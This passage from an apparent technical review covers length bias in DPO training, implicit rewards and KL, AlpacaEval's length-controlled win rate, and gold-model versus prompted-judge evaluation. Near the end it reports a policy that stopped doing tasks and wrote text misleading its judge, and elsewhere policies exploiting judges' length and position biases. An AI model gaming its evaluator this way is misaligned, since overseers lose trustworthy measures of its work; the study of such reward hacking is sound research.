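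Human labels would also help, but people are not neutral about length either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model that followed a rule favoring longer answers matched about 57 percent of human choices in two large datasets. It also cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects useful content. So a judge that prefers longer answers may agree with people, and some of what it rewards may be real quality.

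### Why length and KL can't replace each other

Average length is much easier to measure than KL because it needs no reference model. But Park and colleagues found that the two were only weakly correlated across their values of β and α. The penalized runs that matched the average length of standard runs at β = 0.5 had significantly higher KLs.

A policy can also double its length with very little drift. Dialogue lengths in Anthropic-HH have a standard deviation close to their mean, as in an exponential distribution. If the reference model's lengths follow such a distribution with mean $\mu$ and the policy's follow one with mean $2\mu$, the KL between the two length distributions is

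$$\log\frac{\mu}{2\mu} + \frac{2\mu}{\mu} - 1 = 1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

The policy can lengthen its dialogue responses by becoming only a little less likely to stop at each token, which could be why length nearly doubled so early in the dialogue run. Summary lengths cluster more tightly around their mean, so doubling them requires a larger KL divergence. If summary lengths are normally distributed with the data's standard deviation of 13.9 tokens, doubling their mean of 37.9 tokens requires a KL of at least $(37.9/13.9)^2/2 \approx 3.7$ nats.

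A policy can also drift without changing the length of its answers, by replacing most of its wording. A developer would miss this drift by tracking only length, and could miss a doubling in length by tracking only KL.

### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward favored long answers. On the dataset's answers, they found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length, and a negative correlation with a strong penalty. On answers that the policies wrote themselves, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in implicit reward (the $R^2$ of a linear regression), which corresponds to correlations of about 0.55 to 0.68. The penalty weakened this link but did not remove it. Lamparth and colleagues report that length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in 11 of the 12 penalized settings.

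*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the implicit reward to pick winners and losers among generated answers. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had almost no such gap.

Checking stored pairs would have missed the problem in both studies. Park and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward exploits length on answers unlike its training data, much as a separate reward model can during reinforcement learning.

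The regression doesn't prove this by itself, however. On text sampled from the policy, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence and so never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to collect more implicit reward even if training never changed the policy's preference for length. Suppose each token adds a log-ratio with mean $c$ and standard deviation $s$, independently of the other tokens and of the length $T$. Then

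$$R^2 = \frac{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T) + s^2\,\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

With $c = 0.05$, $s = 0.35$ and a mean length of 150 tokens (standard deviation 75), length explains 43 percent of the variance. On stored answers, where the average log-ratio per token can be close to zero, it would explain almost none. This invented policy has no preference for length, yet it reproduces the contrast Park and colleagues found. Their sampled answers also doubled in length, which is more direct evidence that their policy had learned to write more.

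Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran a similar regression of the log-ratio on length for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it explained more at smaller KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

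Accumulation over tokens could explain the difference between model sizes, since the smallest model drifted furthest at the same β. It doesn't explain why the link is stronger at small KL budgets, because if drift accumulates over tokens, a larger average log-ratio per token should strengthen the link. The stronger link at small budgets does fit the dialogue run, in which length changed first. Liu and colleagues found further support for the role of capability. Their method discounts the extra tokens of the longer answer in a pair, and it worked best with a heavier discount for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 3 8B, which is smaller but more capable.

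The $R^2$ values from the two studies may not be comparable. The equation in the later study has no intercept, and software often computes $R^2$ for such equations relative to zero instead of the mean. For the invented policy, this would raise $R^2$ from 43 to 79 percent.

Even a complete set of scores on stored answers can't show whether a length penalty has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that differ only in the reference model. All scores on the stored answers are identical, including any based on the true reward, but the optimized policies differ. In one case, the penalty on a feature such as length works. In others, the policy shifts to a different unwanted feature or loses true reward.

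In a reinforcement learning experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, strengthening a length penalty shortened average answers from 204 to 170 tokens without changing accuracy on a multiple-choice test. But the model expressed more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent.

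## How AlpacaEval corrects win rates for length

A developer who can't stop a policy from writing longer answers can still try to remove the effect of length from its score. AlpacaEval has done this by default since March 2024, according to its documentation. The length-controlled win rate (the corrected rate, for short) comes from Dubois and colleagues. It is a causal estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as those of the baseline, the model that wrote the comparison answers.

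The method treats length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of model affects the verdict. A model can win because its answers are better or because they are longer, and the correction is meant to remove the part of the model's effect that passes through length.

### The regression

For instruction $x$, let $d_x$ be the length of the evaluated model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of these differences over all instructions. A logistic regression predicts the probability $p_x$ that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer:

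$$p_x = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{d_x}{s_d} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The model term $\theta$ is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\phi$ measures how much the verdicts depend on length. The difficulty of the instruction is $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ sets how strongly this model's results follow it. The hyperbolic tangent squashes the length difference into the range from −1 to 1, so each further increase in length matters less. To get the corrected rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the 805 instructions:

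$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma\left(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Suppose $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 1$, and the model's answer to an instruction with $\gamma_x = 0$ is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, the log-odds of winning are 0.36 and the predicted preference is 59 percent. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the preference is 40 percent. If this instruction were typical, the raw win rate would be about 59 percent and the corrected one about 40, so the model would beat the baseline only because it writes more. If its answer were two or three standard deviations longer, the raw prediction would be 64 percent and the corrected one would still be 40.

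The corrected win rate is symmetric like the raw one, because swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, and every term is zero when a model is compared with itself.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction from the pooled verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120, with $\psi$ fixed at 1. They then hold the difficulties constant and fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately on its own 805 verdicts, using regularization (a penalty on large coefficients) and five-fold cross-validation to limit overfitting. Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one leaves the old scores unchanged. The correction requires no more calls to the judge, so a developer can apply it to verdicts collected earlier.

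### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues asked each of six models to answer concisely, normally and in as much detail as possible. The weights stayed the same, so a score that measures the model rather than its prompt should not change much.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw: difference | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed | Corrected: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
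| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrinks from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappears. The other models' ranges change less. The range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 falls from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grows from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues measure variation relative to each model's average score, and find that it falls from 25 percent to 10. Even a perfect correction might not make a model's scores equal, since a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful.

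The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The improvement is likely real, but its bootstrap p-value of 0.07 narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Arena did not correct its votes for length at the time, so if the higher correlation is real, the judge's preference for length must have distorted the ranking more than the voters' preference did.

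The models that dropped most in rank were open models that had gone through preference training. A Mistral model trained with DPO and set to use the best of 16 sampled answers lost eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places.

### Truncated answers and other corrections

The correction can be gamed by truncating bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent. But the losses coincided perfectly with short answers, so a plain regression attributed them to length and gave a corrected rate of 25.9 percent. The published method therefore adds weak regularization on $\phi$, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model term first.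 This lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval: A Simple Way to Debias Automatic Evaluators" compares the regression with two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

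| Score | Correlation with Arena | Variation with verbosity prompt | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Length balancing is a poor choice for DPO models in particular, because nearly all their answers may be longer than the baseline's. If only 40 of 805 answers are shorter, those 40 verdicts count for half the score, and the score's standard error is about 4 points instead of 1.8.

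*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) adjusts the reference answers instead of the statistics. Its method, AdapAlpaca, matches their length to that of the tested model's answers, so the judge compares answers of similar length without extrapolation. However, shortening or expanding an answer can alter its meaning or quality. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the scores of reward models used as judges and uses the AlpacaEval regression as one of its baselines.

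### What the length term can't separate

The regression uses only lengths, verdicts and difficulties, so it can't distinguish useful length from padding. Suppose that on half the instructions a checkpoint's answers are longer than the baseline's because they include a correct explanation, and the checkpoint wins 70 percent of these comparisons. On the other half the lengths are equal and it wins 50 percent. The raw win rate is 60 percent. Leaving aside regularization and difficulty, the regression fits these results exactly with $\theta = 0$ and a positive $\phi$, and the corrected rate is 50 percent. If the extra text were instead empty phrases that the judge liked just as much, both rates would be the same.

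*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a related distinction by splitting the win rate into desirability and information mass, since length can also reflect content. The correction may also remove credit for length that people want. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that, in tests with the first version of the benchmark, the preference for longer answers was 0.68 for the GPT-4 judge and 0.64 for human raters, although its maintainers suspect that the way they collected human labels caused part of the human preference. The correction is meant to approximate a judge with no preference for length, rather than one that likes length as much as people do.

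AlpacaEval also uses the same $\phi$ for every instruction, whether it asks for one word or an essay. If the judge rewards length only in essays, the correction will be too strong for short factual questions and too weak for essays. These errors may not cancel out when training lengthens one kind of answer more than the other.

Other features of style still affect the corrected win rate. The same GPT-4 judge had a preference of 0.69 for answers that contain lists. A policy that learned to write lists without writing longer answers would keep that whole advantage after correction. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, treat the influence of style on judges as a failure mode in comparisons of preference-trained models. The null model, whose single uninformative answer fooled the judge, reached a corrected win rate of 86.5 percent. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues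 (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, cite this figure as a warning about the benchmark.

Chatbot Arena has applied a similar correction to human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang add four features to the site's Bradley-Terry regression: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had the largest effect. When the regression controls for all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fall below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rise substantially.

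Arena's length feature starts from the difference in tokens divided by the sum of the two lengths, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 by 0.02. AlpacaEval treats both 20-token gaps alike. Arena also fits one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one per model.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. For example, a chain of reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression doesn't account for that. Arena, the organization behind the site, later added a control for sentiment and gave the same warning, because a positive tone may only be correlated with good answers.

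### From different models to checkpoints of one run

Dubois and colleagues validated the correction by comparing different models, or one model under different prompts. In a DPO run, the weights change, and length and content change together. It is therefore still unproved that a rise in the corrected win rate from one checkpoint to the next means people would prefer the later checkpoint's answers at equal length.

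There is a statistical problem as well. Every checkpoint gets its own $\phi$, and errors in $\phi$ carry over into the corrected rate. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of $\tanh(d_x/s_d)$ over $n$ instructions. For win rates near 50 percent and verdicts of 0 or 1, ignoring regularization and difficulty, the standard error in percentage points is roughly

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{m^2}{s^2}}.$$

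With $n = 805$ and $m = s = 0.5$, this is 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the raw win rate. If nearly every answer is much longer than the baseline's, $m$ approaches 1, $s$ approaches zero, and the length and model terms become indistinguishable in the data. Regularization then keeps $\phi$ small, so most of any length effect stays in the model term and the corrected rate stays close to the raw one. The correction may therefore be weakest for policies that have become uniformly wordy.

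The software doesn't report this uncertainty. It prints a standard error for the corrected rate, but Tsai and colleagues point out that this is the error of the regression fit, not sampling error. It was at most 0.26 points in their evaluations. A developer could estimate the uncertainty better by resampling the instructions many times and refitting the regression each time. Fitting all checkpoints together with one shared length coefficient, as Arena does for models, would make the correction less noisy, provided the judge responds to length in the same way throughout the run.

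Tsai and colleagues also provide something close to a series of checkpoints. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in three iterations. In each one, the current model wrote five answers per prompt, GPT-4o rated them alongside its own answer, and the model then trained with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings were far enough apart. GPT-4o was also the judge and the opponent in these results:

| Checkpoint | Mistral: raw | Mistral: corrected | Mistral: characters | Llama: raw | Llama: corrected | Llama: characters |
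|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.5% | 6.8% | 1,375 | 35.5% | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| Iteration 1 | 10.6% | 9.9% | 2,424 | 43.0% | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| Iteration 2 | 13.5% | 13.6% | 5,365 | 44.7% | 41.6% | 3,626 |
| Iteration 3 | 18.5% | 18.4% | 7,506 | 48.3% | 45.3% | 3,786 |

Mistral's answers became more than five times as long, yet the final correction is a tenth of a point. Perhaps GPT-4o didn't reward the extra text, or perhaps it rewarded moderate length but penalized the most bloated answers, and the two effects canceled. Or the lengths may have grown so uniformly that the regression could no longer detect their effect. The two win rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Plotting the verdicts against the length differences would help, as would reporting $\phi$.

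In another result from the same study, the correction reverses the apparent effect of training. Against the June 2023 GPT-4, the starting Llama model had a raw win rate of 62.2 percent and a corrected rate of 49.6 percent. After ordinary offline DPO, with answers of nearly the same average length, the raw rate fell about 8 points to 54.1 percent, while the corrected rate rose about 17 points to 66.4 percent. The two DPO figures may have been swapped, since 66.4 raw and 54.1 corrected would match the pattern in all the other Llama results against this opponent. If they are correct as reported, the fitted length effects of the two models must have had opposite signs.

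### The benchmark in 2026

AlpacaEval is still in use, but nobody can run its standard version through OpenAI's ordinary service any more. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot that served as default judge and baseline under two shutdown dates, March 26 and October 23, 2026, both now past. The baseline's saved answers remain usable, so researchers mainly need a new judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline and GPT-4.1 as the judge, and reports length-corrected win rates of 21.6 percent for its own method and 16.4 percent for DPO. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) returns to the much older text-davinci-003 as the baseline. OpenAI also plans to shut down both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

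The published validation does not cover a new judge. Tsai and colleagues note that the 0.98 correlation holds for the default judge and baseline, not for their own protocol with GPT-4o. The difficulty terms are also estimated from the original judge's verdicts, so a careful user would re-estimate them, which requires answers from many models.

Results from Arena-Hard, another benchmark, suggest that changing the judge can overturn a conclusion. Earlier Arena-Hard results relied on the same retired GPT-4 Turbo snapshot. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge released Llama 3 8B checkpoints from an earlier comparison of preference-training methods. The fine-tuned starting model scored 26.4 percent, the DPO model scored 16.3 percent, and all the other preference-trained models also scored below the starting model. On AlpacaEval, Qu and colleagues' own DPO model had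 a length-corrected win rate of 19.2 percent, against 6.8 percent for its starting model. The benchmarks use different prompts as well as different judges, so the judge may not fully explain the contrast.

Recent DPO papers usually make the corrected rate their main result. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise in the corrected rate from 22.9 to 51.7 percent as its main AlpacaEval result. Qu and colleagues report raw and corrected rates for twelve training methods, each on two base models, and treat the corrected rate as primary. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does the same and adds the average answer length, which shows how much the answers grew.

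Corrected and raw win rates can rank methods differently, so it is useful to report both. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), the new method has a higher corrected win rate than DPO (49.0 vs. 48.2 percent) but a lower raw one (44.8 vs. 47.5 percent), with answers about 9 percent shorter. Both gaps are too small to show which method is better, because each raw rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points and the corrected rates may be noisier.

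## A trained preference model as the gold measure

Tang and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues a year later, used one trained model both to label the preference pairs and to judge the results, which rules out a mismatch between labeller and judge. Tang and colleagues adapted the design from the gold and proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues.

### The controlled set-up

The researchers used four public sets of human preference pairs: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter Google T5 model to predict which of two answers people prefer. Each gold model then relabelled the pairs for its task, and the researchers used these labels instead of the human ones from then on.

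The policies had 770 million parameters in most experiments and trained with the IPO loss. Offline policies learned from the relabelled pairs. For online policies, the researchers first trained a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on those same pairs. The policy then wrote two new answers to each prompt, the proxy picked a winner, and the policy trained on the result. The default run had 4,000 steps of 32 pairs with β at 0.1. (In the appendix's version of the loss, this β sets a target of 5 nats for the difference between the two log-ratios. The main text prints the target as β/2, which contradicts its own statement that a larger β restrains the policy more.)

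At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated KL from 256 sampled answers and measured the win rate on 2,048 prompts. The gold model compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, which had trained online against the gold model itself rather than a proxy. A win rate of 50 percent is therefore a demanding standard, because it means matching a policy that had direct access to the measure of quality. All prompts came from the training splits, so the experiment did not test performance on new prompts.

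### What the gold model adds and what it gives up

In this design, the gold model both labels the training data and evaluates the outputs, so the labels and the evaluation follow the same preferences. The gold model always gives the same label to the same pair, so the labels contain no disagreement between raters. Its judgments are also easy to produce, so a win rate can be computed from 2,048 of them, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

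The win rate still rose and then fell as KL grew, for both online and offline policies on all four tasks. Online policies had higher win rates at a given KL and higher peak win rates.

The drawback of using a gold model is that its scores may not match human judgment. The gold model learned from human comparisons of stored answers, but it has to score answers from policies that have drifted away from them. In the experiment, the proxy, which is also a trained model, agreed with the gold model less and less as an online policy moved away from the stored pairs. The gold model's agreement with people may decline in the same way, but nobody collected human verdicts on the new answers. The proxy and gold models also belonged to the same family and were trained on the same prompts and answers, so they may disagree less than a real reward model and people would.

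### Good classifiers that write worse answers

Tang and colleagues also measured how often each policy's implicit reward agreed with the gold labels, using 256 training pairs at a time. Offline training raised this accuracy from chance to between 60 and 70 percent. The online policies wrote better answers, even though their accuracy stayed slightly below 50 percent, which is hard to distinguish from chance given a standard error of 3 points.

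Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Rafailov and colleagues had found the same on Reddit summaries, where noisy human labels or a difference in taste between people and GPT-4 Turbo could have hidden a relation. Neither explanation applies here. However, this evidence is narrower because it comes from a single run per task at the default settings, so it covers changes during training but not differences between settings.

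Online training doesn't optimize accuracy on any fixed set of pairs, so Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that higher accuracy makes answers worse, even though pooling the online and offline policies would suggest it. As an online policy learns from its current answers, its answers change and the stored pairs become less relevant.

A policy that ranks a preference pair correctly can still write worse answers than one that ranks it wrongly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reference model gives 10 percent probability each to a chosen answer, a rejected answer and a third answer outside the data. One policy ends with 1 percent on the chosen answer, 1.1 percent on the rejected one and 90 percent on the third, so it gets the pair wrong. Another gets the pair right, with 2 percent on the chosen answer and 1 percent on the rejected one, but puts 90 percent on a fourth answer.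 If the third answer is excellent and the fourth is nonsense, the first policy is far better.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether policies could rank pairs of their own answers. In theory, an ideal one could. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the gold model prefers answer $y$ to an answer drawn from the distribution behind the dataset. With the β of their appendix, the ideal IPO policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(p(y)/\beta)$, so for any two answers

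$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(y_1) - p(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the gold model's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the higher $p$ is always the preferred one, and the ideal policy ranks every pair correctly. None of the trained policies, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own answers significantly better than chance, so all of them were far from the ideal policy, including those that produced good answers.

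Better training answers did not solve the problem in another experiment, where a fully trained online policy wrote both answers in every pair, the gold model labelled them, and a new offline policy trained on the labelled pairs. The new policy's win rate rose only slightly above the starting model's, although the theory predicts an improvement on the policy that wrote the data. The theory assumes that the data cover every possible answer, which real datasets never do. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so a policy can lower it by ranking one good answer above another without becoming likely to write either.

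### How little writing ability high accuracy requires

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a policy can rank answers perfectly while almost never writing a correct one. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer with probability $q$. Multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect ones alone and rescale so that the total is one. Every correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ above that of every incorrect answer, so the accuracy is 100 percent. The probability of writing a correct answer is

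$$\frac{q\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1 - q + q\,e^{\delta/\beta}} \;\le\; q\,e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1 and a margin of 1, the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is about 22,000. The policy then writes a correct answer 2.2 percent of the time if $q$ is one in a million, and 0.002 percent of the time if $q$ is one in a billion. In both cases, the accuracy is perfect and the DPO loss is 0.31 per pair.

The researchers then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every node once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained Pythia 1B on pairs in which the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected one was not. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3 percent of pairs on new networks, but the model wrote no valid route for any network in the training or test set. A model can therefore have near-perfect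 accuracy on held-out pairs without being able to produce the answers. The task was probably beyond the model from the start, so the experiment doesn't suggest that training harmed its writing.

### Why accuracy may not carry over to new wording

Razin and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why implicit rewards often rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than an explicit reward model does. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. An explicit reward model adds one layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole answer into a score, while the implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

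The difference is easiest to see with answers of one token. Let $h$ be the network's representation of the prompt and $u_v$ the output vector for token $v$. The log-probability of $v$ is $u_v \cdot h$ minus a normalizing term that is the same for all tokens, so

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = (u_{y_w} - u_{y_l}) \cdot h.$$

If training adjusts only the output vectors, this pair changes only the vectors of $y_w$ and $y_l$. Two tokens that never occur as answers in the training data keep their vectors, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts. If ties count as half correct, accuracy on pairs of such tokens is exactly 50 percent. An explicit reward model scores all answers with the same weights, so training on "yes" can also raise the score of "sure" if the network represents the two similarly.

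The proof covers only a simplified case, because real training also changes the internal representations and real answers are longer. For longer answers, the analysis suggests that the result can be worse than chance. A paraphrase differs from the chosen answer at some token positions, and the different tokens compete for probability there, so raising the chosen answer's reward can lower the paraphrase's.

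A small experiment compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, using four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, the chosen answers expressed agreement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Implicit rewards ranked the original answers perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of those answers, implicit rewards were about 2 percent accurate, while explicit reward models were 100 percent accurate.

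The differences were less extreme in realistic data. These accuracies are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | the same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
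| RewardMATH (mathematics) | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. But a DPO policy that drifts usually answers the same kinds of prompts in new words, so the tests with altered wording resemble drift most closely. In the mathematics runs, accuracy was 97 percent on held-out pairs but 51.5 percent on similar problems from another source, and a developer who checked only the held-out pairs would have missed the drop.

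The gap in accuracy between implicit and explicit rewards varies between studies. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit rewards fitted the training data about as well as explicit ones, but their accuracy was 3 percent lower on average in five tests on unfamiliar data, and 7 percent lower at worst. Tang and colleagues found a larger gap even on training pairs, where their proxy models reached 70 to 90 percent accuracy. However, those proxies had an advantage because they took both answers as input together.

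Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made a closer comparison on Reddit summaries. They trained an explicit reward model, a policy without a reference model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. Held-out accuracy was highest for the explicit model and lowest for DPO. When they used each one to pick the best of several sampled summaries, the quality of the picks followed the same order. Accuracy did predict performance, at least across these three kinds of model, but the task was to select from finished answers, and a DPO policy in ordinary use has to write a good answer without that step.

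Swamy and colleagues think that a reward is often simpler to learn than a policy that writes well, just as checking a solution can be easier than finding one. In the Hamiltonian-cycle result, however, the implicit reward was slightly better at ranking than the explicit one, which counts against this idea as an explanation for the gap in accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that the idea may still help explain why policies trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning write differently.

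### Win rate against KL in a later gold-model study

Nguyen and colleagues used a Llama 3.1 8B reward model as their gold model, trained on human preferences from both the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. It agreed with 75.2 percent of held-out human labels, which is some evidence that it ranks stored answers similarly to humans.

To measure the win rate, the researchers sampled two summaries for each of 512 held-out prompts. A summary won if the gold model scored it above the dataset's preferred summary. This baseline is much weaker than the one Tang and colleagues used, and win rates reached about 92 percent in one set of runs. The researchers plotted the win rate against the square root of the KL divergence for β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate fell at high KL with or without a length penalty.

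The paper's formula for the KL estimate on the horizontal axis is $k_3$ with one ratio upside down. It adds $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1$ to the log-ratio, where the correct term is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$. For the one-token policy (0.9, 0.1) and an even reference model, the printed formula averages 1.01 instead of 0.368. But the plots can't come from applying this formula to whole answers. Some policies had a square-root KL of about 5.5, or 30 nats, so the extra term would average at least $e^{30} - 1$, or about ten trillion. The code probably used a different version. If it used the correct $k_3$ on whole answers, most samples would miss the rare large ratios and give an estimate about 1 nat too low, a small error at 30 nats.

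The sampling settings could matter more. The researchers sampled the judged summaries at temperature 0.7 and excluded improbable tokens, so the win rate is for a sharper distribution than the trained policy. If they reused those summaries to estimate KL, that estimate would be biased too.

### How trained gold models and prompted judges fail

Position bias can affect any judge that reads two answers together. Tang and colleagues randomized the order while training their preference models, but some bias remained, and online training easily exploited it. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders. If $r(x, y_1, y_2)$ is the predicted probability that the first answer wins, they preferred $y_1$ whenever

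$$r(x, y_1, y_2) - r(x, y_2, y_1) > 0.$$

Suppose a model gives 0.70 to $y_1$ when $y_1$ comes first and 0.75 to $y_2$ when $y_2$ comes first. Each order alone favors whichever answer comes first, but the difference is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, so $y_2$ wins. The reward model of Nguyen and colleagues scores each answer separately, so order can't affect its scores.

A trained gold model also avoids a problem seen in the 2023 DPO paper, where GPT-4's verdicts changed with its instructions. Anyone who keeps its weights can repeat the measurement later, which is impossible with a retired judge such as GPT-4 Turbo. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) describes the trade-off as some loss of generality in return for lower cost and better reproducibility.

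*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that fine-tuning a judge on a single task turns it into a task-specific classifier that overfits its training data. A prompted general-purpose model has been trained on far more kinds of text, so it may be better at judging the unusual answers of a policy that has drifted a long way.

Trained and prompted judges also get their biases from different sources. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, judges trained on human verdicts inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the people who gave them. If those people overrated long answers, a gold model trained on their verdicts will overrate them too, and no measurement inside the experiment can reveal the mistake. Prompted judges have other biases, such as a preference for their own writing.

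A trained reward model and a prompted judge make different errors, so it helps to use both. Nguyen and colleagues used both to compare five training methods on Anthropic's dialogues. The two judges agreed on the best method, but the reward model ranked DPO with a length penalty second and the prompted judge ranked it last, a disagreement that only human verdicts could settle. The prompted judge is listed as GPT-4 in the results table but as GPT-4o mini in the appendix.

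The gold judge and the judge used in training can also both be wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a prompted model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold measure. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used reinforcement learning to train policies against those judges. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the policies' gold scores eventually fell, as in earlier experiments. When the smaller judges had also learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning, the policies' gold scores rose to very high levels, and overoptimization seemed to have disappeared.

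The policy that the researchers examined most closely had stopped doing the tasks and was instead writing text that misled the judge. GPT-4.1, judging different prompts on the Arena-Hard benchmark, preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time. In offline DPO, no judge scores the policy's own answers during training, so the policy is less likely to learn such a trick. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers, and all of the roughly 100 they inspected used the same strategy.

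## Why loss and ranking accuracy can improve while win rate falls

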